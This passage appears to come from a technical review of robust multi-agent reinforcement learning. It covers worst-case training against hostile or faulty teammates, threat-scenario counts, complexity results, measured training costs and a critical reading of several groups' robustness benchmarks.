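| Expected return, with failure probability $b$ | $10(1-b)$ | 4 | Lift if $b < 0.6$ |
| Normal plus worst-case return | 10 | 8 | Lift |
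| Largest regret (lower is better) | 4 | 6 | Lift |
| Entropic value, $\tau = 0.1$ | 6.20 | 4 | Lift |
| Entropic value, $\tau = 0.5$ | 2.59 | 4 | Work alone |

The mixed objective and the regret rule agree here because they have the same threshold for working alone. If working alone earned $c$ instead of 4, the mixed objective would compare 10 with $2c$, and the regret rule would compare $c$ with $10 - c$. Whatever the actual failure rate, both would switch to working alone when $c$ exceeds 5, as a defender would if it expected half of all partners to fail.

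They differ once the defender may randomise. The mixed objective still favours lifting every time, but lifting 60% of the time reduces the largest regret to 2.4 with either kind of partner. The entropic rule does use the partner's expected behaviour, and it switches to working alone when $\tau$ exceeds about 0.3. The game does not determine the right value of $\tau$, so the designer must decide how much average return to give up for safety.

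### No guarantee against an attacker

Critics can object that this preparation leaves out hostile partners, the case that worries them most. ROTATE excludes incompetent partners on purpose, and RPG excludes irrational ones. The guarantee of Villin and colleagues covers only partners close to the training population, and an attacker who always holds back is as far as possible from a partner who always lifts. Agents that adapt readily to a partner's habits may also be easier to mislead. The anticlockwise cook reduced a score of 240 to 4.6 while playing sensibly, and an attacker could do the same on purpose.

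Supporters of training with plausible partners can reply that in many cooperative tasks, no agent can guarantee a worthwhile return with a hostile partner. In the coin game, every agent earned zero against an unrestricted adversary, however it had trained, because the adversary collected no coins. Training against hostile partners can also make an agent worse at working with difficult but willing ones. In foraging, ROTATE reached 79% of the best possible return with its worst test partner, while the agent trained with return-minimising partners reached 15%. In Asymmetric Advantages, where an agent can work alone, ROTATE reached 56% and the other agent 64%.

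The reply is weaker when failure is heavily penalised. If a failed lift earned the team −1,000 instead of 0, working alone would have the higher expected return once more than about 0.6% of partners failed. A designer who considers only plausible partners would then need a very accurate estimate of how rare implausible ones are.

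## How much of the computing cost is unavoidable

The amount of computation max-min training needs depends on the number of threat scenarios, how hard each one is to solve, and how much of the work an algorithm can skip. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that training against every scenario is intractable because the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the size of the team. In their own timings, however, the methods that prepare for worst-case teammates took between 1.4 and 4.6 times as long as ordinary training.

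### Counting the threat scenarios

If any set of agents may turn hostile, a team of $N$ agents has $2^N - 1$ scenarios with at least one attacker. If at most $k$ agents can turn hostile, the number is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{N}{j}.$$

| Agents | One attacker | At most two | At most three | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
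| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | 20,875 | about $10^{15}$ |

For a fixed cap of $k$ attackers, the number of scenarios grows roughly as $N^k$, which is polynomial in the team size $N$. Doubling the team from 10 to 20 agents multiplies the number of scenarios by about four with at most two attackers, and by about a thousand with no cap. Polynomial growth depends on keeping the cap fixed as the team grows. If up to a third of the team can be attackers, there are 175 scenarios with ten agents and about 53 million with thirty.

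Many scenarios are also duplicates. If agents of the same kind share one policy and start in interchangeable positions, only the number of attackers of each kind matters. A StarCraft team of two Stalkers and four Zealots then has 14 different scenarios instead of 63.

Training for a pure max-min objective requires only the largest sets of attackers. An attacker can always imitate the agent it replaced, so adding an attacker never raises the worst-case return. With at most two attackers among ten agents, the 45 pairs cover all 55 scenarios with one or two attackers. Without a cap on the number of attackers, the largest set is the whole team, which leaves no defenders, so every policy has the same worst-case return.

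Some objectives, such as the mixed objective, average over the full set of scenarios, but a random sample is enough to estimate that average. If returns lie between 0 and 20, the average over 100 randomly drawn scenarios has a standard error of at most 1, whether there are a thousand scenarios or a quadrillion. Sampling is much worse at finding rare disasters. If one scenario in 1,023 is catastrophic, 100 random draws miss it about 91% of the time.

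### How hard one scenario is

Each scenario contains its own hard problem. When the defenders are frozen, a single attacker faces a POMDP, and several attackers with separate observations face a Dec-POMDP. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in the early 2000s that Dec-POMDPs with a limited number of steps are NEXP-complete, even with two agents. This means they are among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. The corresponding single-attacker problem is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory and is probably easier.

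An attack that is harder to compute is not necessarily more dangerous. If one hacker controls all the compromised agents and can combine their observations instantly, the group acts as a single player and faces a POMDP again. This attack does at least as much harm as one by separate attackers, although computing it is probably in an easier complexity class.

An ordinary team with no attackers already faces a Dec-POMDP, so these results also do not show that the difficulty comes from robustness.

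Max-min training adds a difficulty because, with neural networks, the return is neither concave in the defenders' parameters nor convex in the attackers', so a local solution is not guaranteed to be a global one. Sun and colleagues note that such problems are intractable in general, and that even finding the exact range of a neural network's output is NP-complete. M3DDPG and ROMAX therefore only approximate the worst case.

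### A team against one known adversary

Efficient algorithms with guarantees exist for a team that faces a single known adversary. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its policy alone. In each round, every team member independently takes a gradient step, and the adversary then switches to its best reply. After enough rounds, a linear program computes the adversary's final policy.

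The running time is polynomial in the number of states, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $1/\epsilon$ and the sum of the players' action counts. If one agent in a team of ten turns against the others and each agent has nine actions, that sum is 90. An algorithm that treated the other nine agents as one player would have to handle about 387 million joint actions.

The result covers a former teammate turned adversary, but only in a fixed scenario where the defenders know which agent is hostile, all players see the full state, and the number of states is finite. Running the algorithm for each of the ten possible attackers would produce ten separate sets of policies, not one policy that defenders could use without knowing which agent had turned.

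An equilibrium can also give the team much less than the max-min return. Suppose that two defenders each choose left or right while an adversary guesses a side. The team earns 1 if both defenders choose the same side and the adversary guesses the other, and 0 otherwise. If each defender tosses a coin, the team earns 0.25 on average whatever the adversary does, and no other pair of independent policies guarantees more. But there is also an equilibrium in which both defenders always go left and the adversary always guesses left. The team then earns 0, and neither defender can improve this by switching alone, because the two would no longer match. The defenders' gradient is zero at this equilibrium, so a gradient method that starts there will not leave it.

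Finding the max-min policy is harder in general. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) proves that approximating an equilibrium in one-step adversarial team games is CLS-complete. An algorithm can solve any problem in CLS by repeatedly improving a candidate solution, but it may need an enormous number of steps. Earlier researchers had shown that finding the team's max-min strategy is FNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any search problem whose solutions are easy to check.

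CLS-completeness is compatible with the polynomial running time of Kalogiannis and colleagues. Their bound grows with $1/\epsilon$, so each extra digit of accuracy multiplies the bound by ten or more. Rough solutions therefore take little computation, but the hardness result concerns solutions accurate to many digits, which may take much more.

The two defenders in the example could earn 0.5 if they shared a coin toss that the adversary could not see. This would work against an outside opponent, but an attacker that has taken over a teammate would also have any random seed the team agreed on beforehand.

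Results for several attackers depend on whether the attackers interact. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, study games in which every pair of players plays a separate two-player game and each player's payoff is the sum over their games. They prove that finding an equilibrium between two teams is at least as hard as any problem in CLS, and that the problem is itself in CLS if one team consists of independent adversaries. The second result does not cover attackers that coordinate. According to *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026), the general case long resisted analysis because hardness proofs for ordinary multiplayer games do not transfer to games with only two, exactly opposed, objectives.

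### Robust games and the curse of multiagency

In many algorithms, the number of samples needed for learning grows with the number of joint actions, which multiplies with every added agent. Researchers call this the curse of multiagency. It is separate from the growth in threat scenarios. Ten agents with nine actions each have about 3.5 billion joint actions but 1,023 threat scenarios.

Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the exponential growth for a class of robust Markov games. In these games, each agent prepares for the worst transition probabilities within a distance $\sigma$ of a reference model. With $S$ states, $H$ steps per episode, $A_i$ actions for agent $i$ and an error of at most $\epsilon$, an earlier bound and the new one are, apart from constants, logarithms and a factor they have in common,

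$$\frac{S H^3 \prod_i A_i}{\epsilon^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{S H^6 \sum_i A_i}{\epsilon^4}.$$

The new bound replaces the product with a sum but has higher powers of $H$ and $1/\epsilon$. Suppose episodes last 150 steps, each agent has nine actions, rewards are at most 1 per step, and the error is 1% of the maximum return. The new bound is then about 26 times smaller than the old one for ten agents, but more than 8,000 times larger for four. Shi and colleagues caution that the two bounds apply to different kinds of game, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Both bounds are also far too large for practical use. For ten agents, the new one is about 200 trillion samples per state.

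The worst case takes little computation to find. The most harmful change within distance $\sigma$ moves a probability of $\sigma$ from the best next states to the worst one. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, and the worst state in the game is worth 0. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the expected value falls from 9.4 to 7.4. This calculation doesn't require training an attacker, but it allows jumps to states that no teammate could cause.

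The method is mainly about uncertain environments, but it partly covers teammates. It averages the reference probabilities over the other agents' policies and allows deviations of up to $\sigma$ from that average. A hostile teammate is within this range if it changes the next-state probabilities by no more than $\sigma$ at every step. In the lifting game, a partner that holds back is within the range only if $\sigma = 1$. At that value, any state can follow any action, so an agent's choices affect only its immediate reward.

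The algorithm also needs a simulator that can produce samples from any state and joint action. It finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal selects the agents' policies and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal. This condition is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, which can require exponentially many samples to learn in general games.

Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, extend the approach to very large or infinite state spaces. They describe each agent's situation with $d$ features of the state and the agent's own action, and their method needs about $H^9 d^3/\epsilon^4$ samples. The reference model must be linear in these features. The allowed deviations have the same form as before, so the limit on hostile teammates remains.

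Giving each agent its own features matters because, without helpful structure, the number of joint-action features can grow exponentially with the number of agents. With six actions per agent, two agents have 36 joint actions and ten have about 60 million. The guarantee that Gonzales and colleagues give for risk-averse agents uses joint-action features, but their experiments had two agents, where this growth is not yet a problem.

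### Measured training times

In their MIR3 preprint, Li, Xu and colleagues report average training times in seconds per epoch, measured on one processor and one graphics card. The StarCraft task has four Marines against three, and the robot task is a simulation in which ten robots gather.

| Method | StarCraft, MADDPG | StarCraft, QMIX | Ten robots, MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
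| MIR3 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| M3DDPG | 0.41 | – | 2.16 |
| RoM-Q | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.43 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 | – | 2.82 |

The robot teams trained for 10 million steps, or about 50,000 episodes. If an epoch is one episode, training took about 8.5 hours with plain MADDPG, 8.8 with MIR3, 22 with ERNIE and 39 with ROMAX. The differences in StarCraft are less certain because the reported margins with MADDPG, 0.11 to 0.16 seconds, are larger than the 0.09-second gap between MIR3 and ERNIE.

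Li, Xu and colleagues write that methods which consider threat scenarios take 29% longer than MIR3 in the first StarCraft column and 149% longer in the robot task. Both figures are for ERNIE, the fastest of these methods. Compared with plain MADDPG, ERNIE takes 43% and 157% longer, and ROMAX takes 71% and 362% longer.

MIR3's own overhead varied widely. It was 3% with ten robots and 11% with four Marines, but the journal version reports 54.76% with nine Marines. Team size alone cannot explain the variation, because the largest team had the smallest overhead. Even with nine Marines, training against threat scenarios took about 75% longer than MIR3, or 2.7 times as long as MADDPG.

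RoM-Q's overhead rose from 50% with four Marines to 298% with ten robots, a factor of six, and M3DDPG's rose by a similar factor. The number of scenarios, only 15 for four Marines, is about 68 times greater for ten robots. These figures show no sign of exponential growth in overhead, but they cannot establish an exact growth rate because the two tasks differ in other ways.

Adding scenarios leaves the running time about the same because the methods skip most of the computation. M3DDPG, ROMAX and ERNIE approximate the worst case without going through the sets of attackers. RoM-Q does consider such sets, but Li, Xu and colleagues set its attack probability to 0.1 in the robot task, which amounts to about 5,000 episodes of attack, or fewer than five for each of the 1,023 scenarios. As the number of scenarios grows exponentially, each one therefore gets fewer attack episodes.

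Implementation also affects the ratios, so a ratio published for one team and network is a poor guide to another. Sun and colleagues found that ROMAX took only 1.08 times as long to run as MADDPG in games with three or four agents. ROMAX solves its relaxed problem twice per agent in every update, so ten robots need more of these calculations. Each calculation is also slower in the robot task because the networks were four times as wide, with 256 units instead of 64.

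Timings for population training are scarcer. Sun and colleagues describe populations as computationally heavy but give no figure, so the sixfold increase over self-play for rational policy gradient is a rough guide.

For other attacker-based methods, the number of learners roughly indicates how much computation is needed. This number grows with team size in ARTS and RADAR but not in MARTA. With ten agents and four severity bands, BATPAL has to cover 40 combinations of attacker and band. Learners can share networks or run in parallel, so these counts do not convert directly into training hours.

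### The cost of testing

Even if designers train a team without attackers, they still need attackers to test whether it is robust. Li, Xu and colleagues used one attacker for each agent and seed, which required 50 attack runs per method in the robot task. When they tested two attackers at once, they drew five scenarios at random.

Testing all 1,023 scenarios with five seeds each would take 5,115 attack runs. If each run took as long as training the robots with plain MADDPG, a single machine would need about five years. Capping the number of attackers at two would reduce this to 275 runs and a little over three months.

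## Whether robustness carries over to threats not met in training

Designers rarely know in advance how a deployed team will fail, so a defence that works only against the threats met in training is of limited use. The hardest check is an attacker that learns at test time to exploit the trained team.

### A new attacker against a finished team

Let $\pi_\alpha^{\text{train}}$ be the attacker that the defenders faced in training. In scenario $\varphi$, a new attacker can lower their return by a further

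$$G(\pi) = V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha^{\text{train}}}(s,\varphi) - \min_{\pi_\alpha} V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s,\varphi).$$

This gap is never negative, because the new attacker could copy the old one. It is zero only if the old attacker was already doing as much harm as possible. Because a learned attacker may miss the most harmful behaviour, experiments tend to underestimate the gap.

In an appendix to the MIR3 preprint, Li, Xu and colleagues compared the returns of M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and RoM-Q under training attacks and test-time attacks. All four methods did well against the attacks they had trained with but failed against the test-time attackers.

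M3DDPG, ROMAX and ERNIE were trained against small deviations by all agents, which did not protect them when the new attacker took full control of one agent. This attacker was a different kind of threat as well as a stronger one. RoM-Q allows a fairer comparison because its training attacker also picks whole actions, but it also earned less reward against the new attacker.

A defence's return against a new attacker is a better measure than the gap between that return and its return against the training attacker. Suppose one team earns 15 against its training attacker and 9 against a new one, while another earns 7 against both. The first team has the larger gap but is safer, because it earns more in both cases. The return against a new attacker can also be measured for MIR3, which has no training attacker.

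Training against attackers can make a team robust to new ones, as it did for EIR-MAPPO in tests by Li, Guo and colleagues. Those teams had at most four agents, and only one could be hostile, so training could cover every scenario well. Kazari and Dán's results suggest some overfitting with a larger team of eleven Marines. EIR-MAPPO beat BATPAL against an attacker trained with EIR-MAPPO, but BATPAL did better in their main tests against three attackers that neither defence had met.

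### Sensor noise, repeated actions and stronger opponents

Most disturbances have no attacker behind them. In the journal version of the MIR3 paper, Li, Xu and colleagues tested three of these on two small StarCraft tasks, with MADDPG as the backbone:

- **Sensor noise:** they added Gaussian noise with a parameter of 0.3 to every agent's observations at every step.
- **Repeated actions:** at each step, each agent had a 30% chance of repeating its previous action instead of choosing a new one.
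- **Stronger opponents:** they raised the difficulty of the computer-controlled enemy from level 7 to level 9.

MIR3 handled these disturbances better than both plain MADDPG and the max-min methods, which improved only slightly on MADDPG. Li, Xu and colleagues explain that worst-case training protects against the disturbances it allows for but does little against ordinary faults outside that set.

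That explanation is plausible for M3DDPG and ROMAX, which prepare for changed actions and not for bad sensors. It is less plausible for ERNIE, which trains agents not to react sharply to changed observations. The noise may have been too large for ERNIE, whose training allowed for changes of only 0.1. M3DDPG's perturbation was so small that its agents may have differed little from ordinary MADDPG agents.

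The disturbances also vary in how much they disrupt play. With four agents, at least one repeats its action in 76% of steps, but an agent that is already shooting at the right enemy loses nothing by shooting again. In StarCraft, difficulty level 9 lets the computer opponent see the whole map and gather resources faster, but these battles have no resources to gather, so the opponent may have been only slightly stronger.

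### Robustness and resilience

A team can cope badly with a disturbance while it lasts and still recover once it ends. In their large empirical study from October 2025, Li, Mao and colleagues call the first ability robustness and the second resilience, and they complain that researchers often use the words interchangeably. Let $u$ be a disturbance drawn from a set $\mathcal{U}$, and let $s_u$ be a state that it leaves behind. Then

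$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0\Big], \qquad J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_u}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s_u\Big].$$

Robustness is the return the team earns during the disturbance. The researchers measure resilience by starting a new episode from the damaged state, with no further disturbance. A robust power grid keeps its voltage steady despite faulty sensors, and a resilient one restores supply after a blackout. Both definitions average over the set of disturbances, whereas the max-min objective uses only the worst one.

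Two examples with simulated drones show that a team can have one property without the other. In the first, two drones had to fly to separate goals while misleading noise affected their observations. They reached roughly the right places but kept drifting away from them. Once the noise stopped, they flew to their goals without trouble, so they were resilient but not robust. In the second example, the drones shared a goal and the researchers added more and larger obstacles. The drones still arrived, with minor collisions. When they started again from the state this had left them in, close to the goal, they accelerated too hard, overshot, and struggled to settle. They were robust but not resilient. (The paper's appendix has the two labels the wrong way round.)

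The drones in the second example failed because they had never learned to start from where they were. Damage had little to do with it, since they were closer to their goal than at a normal start. Resilience in this sense is largely the ability to act well from unfamiliar states.

The definition also leaves out how memory of the attack can affect recovery. Agents start a new episode with a blank history, but a real team would remember what it saw. This matters little for the study's default agents, which have no memory, but it could matter a great deal for a defence such as EIR-MAPPO, whose agents would have to learn to trust a repaired teammate again.

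### What the 82,620 experiments were

Li, Mao and colleagues tested three ordinary algorithms: MADDPG, MAPPO, and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO designed for agents that differ from one another. Of the 18 tasks, spread over four environments, six involve pairs of robotic hands that push, catch or stack objects, six involve drone swarms, three involve traffic, and three involve voltage control in power networks with up to 38 agents.

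Every test ran in simulation, although the researchers call these environments real-world. They also left out the one traffic task that uses a real street network, Monaco's, because its agents have different kinds of observations and actions.

They trained teams in 34 configurations, varying one hyperparameter at a time. A hyperparameter is a setting that the designer chooses, such as the learning rate or the size of the neural network. Each configuration used five random seeds. They then evaluated every team once without a disturbance, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience, which gives

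$$5 \times 18 \times 34 \times 27 = 82{,}620.$$

An "experiment" is therefore one evaluation, and the same count gives 3,060 trained teams. The whole study took about 230,000 hours of graphics card time, or 26 years on a single card.

Twelve of the disturbances come from six methods, each applied either to all agents or to one:

| Method | Observations | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gaussian noise | Random actions |
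| Greedy | The change that most alters the agent's choice at that step | The action with the lowest estimated value or probability |
| Learned | Changes chosen by a trained attacker | Actions chosen by a trained attacker |

The thirteenth disturbance changes properties of the environment itself, such as the mass of an object or the top speed of a car. For this disturbance, the researchers drew 50 settings at random and reported the worst result.

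For actions, the disturbed policy is a mixture of the agent's own policy $\pi$ and the harmful policy $\hat\pi$:

$$\epsilon\, \hat\pi + (1-\epsilon)\, \pi,$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$ when the disturbance affects every agent and $\epsilon = 0.2$ when it affects one. An agent that follows its own policy 80% of the time is unreliable, but nobody has taken it over. An attacker that needed ten steps in a row to lead its teammates into a trap would get them about once in ten million attempts. The appendix contradicts the main text on one point, giving the learned attacker full control when it targets a single agent. If the appendix is right, one of the 13 disturbances is a real takeover. Either way, the study is mostly about milder threats than those that max-min methods and MIR3 aim to withstand.

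### When better teamwork brings robustness

Teams that did well without disturbances generally did well with mild ones, but this relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe. Li, Mao and colleagues measured the relationship with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. For changes to the environment, ordinary performance had a correlation above 0.88 with robustness and above 0.95 with resilience.

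They also report figures of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. These measure how closely the strength of the relationship follows the severity of the disturbance, not how closely robustness follows teamwork.

Part of this pattern is simple arithmetic. A team's score under a disturbance is its normal score minus the damage. If damage varies independently of the normal score, with standard deviations $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_c$, the correlation between the normal and disturbed scores is

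$$\frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_d^2}}.$$

The correlation between scores with and without a disturbance is 0.995 when damage varies a tenth as much as normal performance, and 0.45 when it varies twice as much. A weak disturbance barely changes the scores, so the ranking of the teams hardly changes either. Configurations that never learned the task also raise the correlation, because they score badly with or without a disturbance.

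A designer who expects only mild disturbances can still pick the team that works best, but one who expects severe disturbances needs to prepare for them separately.

MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. Li, Mao and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training, which means its agents learn alongside slightly unreliable partners. They credit the strength of MAPPO and HAPPO partly to a centralised critic, although MADDPG also has one.

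### Whether one kind of robustness brings another

Li, Mao and colleagues correlated the teams' scores under every pair of disturbances to see whether robustness carries over. Correlations were lower between different types of disturbance (observation, action and environment) than between disturbances of the same type. They were also lower between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all. The researchers conclude that robustness does not generalise in either respect, and they advise designers to test each kind of disturbance separately.

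Their headings overstate the evidence by calling these disturbances "uncorrelated". The statistical tests compare groups of correlations and show that some are lower than others, not that any are zero.

The evidence also looks weaker for the number of agents affected than for the type of disturbance. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, and the twelve that affect either one agent or all of them form 66. The reported tests imply 156 and 144 data points, so the researchers seem to have counted each pair at least twice. Counting each pair once would reduce the test statistics for type from 9.53 to about 4.7 for robustness and from 14.51 to about 7.1 for resilience. Both would still exceed the value of about 3.1 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The statistics for one agent against all would fall from 4.36 to about 2 for robustness and from 7.00 to about 3 for resilience, below the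 required value of about 4.

More importantly, none of the teams in this comparison had trained against a disturbance, so the correlations cannot show how a team trained for one problem handles a different one. They show only whether a team that withstands one problem without such training also tends to withstand another.

The researchers cite earlier defences as evidence that robustness may not carry over to new threats. They describe EIR-MAPPO, which trains against changed actions, as still vulnerable to changed observations, although it had outperformed its rivals on tests that included noisy observations. They also note that M3DDPG, which trains against a small threat to all agents, fails against a large threat to one. There is some evidence that robustness can carry over, since the IBAL agents of Lee and colleagues also coped better when teammates were missing, but that threat closely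 resembles the ones they had trained for.

### What tuning alone achieved

Li, Mao and colleagues then chose the best hyperparameters for each task. On average, this raised ordinary cooperation by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%, without any robustness method. In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one hyperparameter mattered more than switching between the three algorithms.

These percentages need some care. The study's measure of relative change for single hyperparameters is

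$$\frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}},$$

where $R$ is the return. If an untrained team earns 0 and the default team earns 10, a rise to 15 is an improvement of 50%. If the default team had learned almost nothing and earned 1, a rise to 5 would be an improvement of 400%. The researchers limited extreme values, but if they used the same measure for the combined settings, tasks on which the default settings worked badly could still account for much of the average.

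The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings by the same scores they report, which can exaggerate the gains. If 30 configurations were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would still look about two standard deviations better than the average. Early stopping, one of the recommended techniques, keeps whichever version of a team has the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience during training. On average it raised robustness by 13.62% and the other two by less than 3%. A designer has to know which disturbances are coming to use it this way, so the gains do not show how well a tuned team would handle unexpected ones.

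A test with ERNIE, the only robustness method in the study, is better evidence that the settings themselves help, because they were selected without using it. The researchers trained ERNIE with the settings they had selected for the ordinary algorithms. Compared with default settings, cooperation rose by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. The tasks and disturbances were the same as before.

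A higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy helped both alone and in combination with other changes. Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that passes on a weak signal for negative inputs, helped on its own, but its coefficient was slightly negative in a regression on combined settings.

Parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network, hurt on average but helped in traffic tasks, where the agents are alike. In a separate test with MAPPO, turning off parameter sharing reduced the reward from 18.62 to 11.58 on a small StarCraft map but raised it from 12,256 to 17,261 in a simulated walking task. Settings tuned on one benchmark can therefore work poorly on another.

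### How far one group's results can be trusted

Simin Li is first author on the EIR-MAPPO and MIR3 papers and the 82,620-experiment study, and Yaodong Yang and Xianglong Liu co-wrote all three. The same code, habits and blind spots can affect all of one group's results, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. However, the group has published its code and criticises its own EIR-MAPPO in the large study.

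The tuning results also make it unclear whether the ranking of methods in the MIR3 experiments would hold with better tuning. Li, Xu and colleagues gave every method the same network and basic settings, including ordinary ReLU units and the same learning rate for policy and critic. The group's later study advises against both choices. MIR3 used these settings too, so this does not show that the comparison favoured it, but settings that suit one method may not suit another.

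The researchers also had to adapt M3DDPG, a method for continuous actions, to StarCraft's discrete actions. A weak result there could reflect the adaptation as much as the original idea.

The altered StarCraft tasks make it hard to compare results across papers. Li, Xu and colleagues kept the battles winnable by adding an ally, and Yuan and colleagues did so by limiting forced actions. Win rates from the two set-ups cannot be compared, even when the units on the map look similar.

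### Comparisons by other groups

Several papers from 2026 allow a partial check. The table lists the robustness methods named in each paper and how they ranked, with the drone test from the MIR3 paper for comparison.

| Researchers | Methods | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Xu and colleagues | MIR3, EIR-MAPPO, ERNIE, RoM-Q | MIR3 first; EIR-MAPPO strong but behind it |
| Kazari and Dán | BATPAL, EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL first against three unseen attackers |
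| Mguni and colleagues | MARTA, EIR-MAPPO | Level with a fixed faulty agent; MARTA first when faults moved between agents |
| Mguni and colleagues | MARTA, M3DDPG | MARTA first |
| Lee and colleagues | IBAL, earlier robust methods | IBAL first |

Every paper ranks its own method first. We would expect this whether or not the methods are improving, because researchers know their own method best and tend to choose tests that suit its purpose.

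Kazari and Dán, at KTH in Stockholm, ran the most useful outside test of EIR-MAPPO. Against their ACT attacker on the five-agent StarCraft map, EIR-MAPPO won less than half as many games as defenders trained specifically for that attacker, while ordinary MAPPO won none. EIR-MAPPO therefore kept its advantage over undefended agents but didn't match the near-perfect performance in its inventors' tests. The reason is unclear because the two groups used different maps and attackers, and may not have tuned EIR-MAPPO equally well.

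Mguni and colleagues found that MARTA outperformed EIR-MAPPO in all four of their games when faults moved between agents, a pattern they say was absent from training. They measured collisions in the traffic game, failures in foraging, captures in the pursuit game, and how often the StarCraft agents focused their fire on one enemy.

This is less direct evidence than it looks that MARTA's robustness carries over to new faults, because the change from training was probably larger for EIR-MAPPO. MARTA's Switcher can cause a fault in any agent at any step of training, so its defenders may already have met faults that move from one agent to another. EIR-MAPPO assumes that the same agent is bad for a whole episode. The StarCraft measure is also indirect, because agents can concentrate their fire and still lose.

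For each team, Mguni and colleagues report the version with the highest average return under the faults used for evaluation, which may inflate the results. Their paper is also not fully independent of the Beihang group's work, since Yaodong Yang is a co-author. They did not test MIR3, and they left out most other robust methods, arguing that those assume different threats.

MIR3, BATPAL and MARTA have each beaten EIR-MAPPO, but in different tasks and against different threats, so these results can't be used to rank the three. For example, a method that ignores its teammates' signals could do best in a drone swarm and worst in a game where a faulty partner needs help.

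The groups agree most clearly about M3DDPG. Phan, Belzner and colleagues ranked it last in 2021, and Guo, Liu and Zhou found no clear benefit over MADDPG in 2025. Mguni and colleagues ranked it below MARTA in a pursuit game much like the predator-prey game in which M3DDPG first succeeded. The pursuit game also used continuous control, which M3DDPG was designed for. Its poor results in the MIR3 experiments are therefore unlikely to be due only to how that group adapted it to StarCraft.
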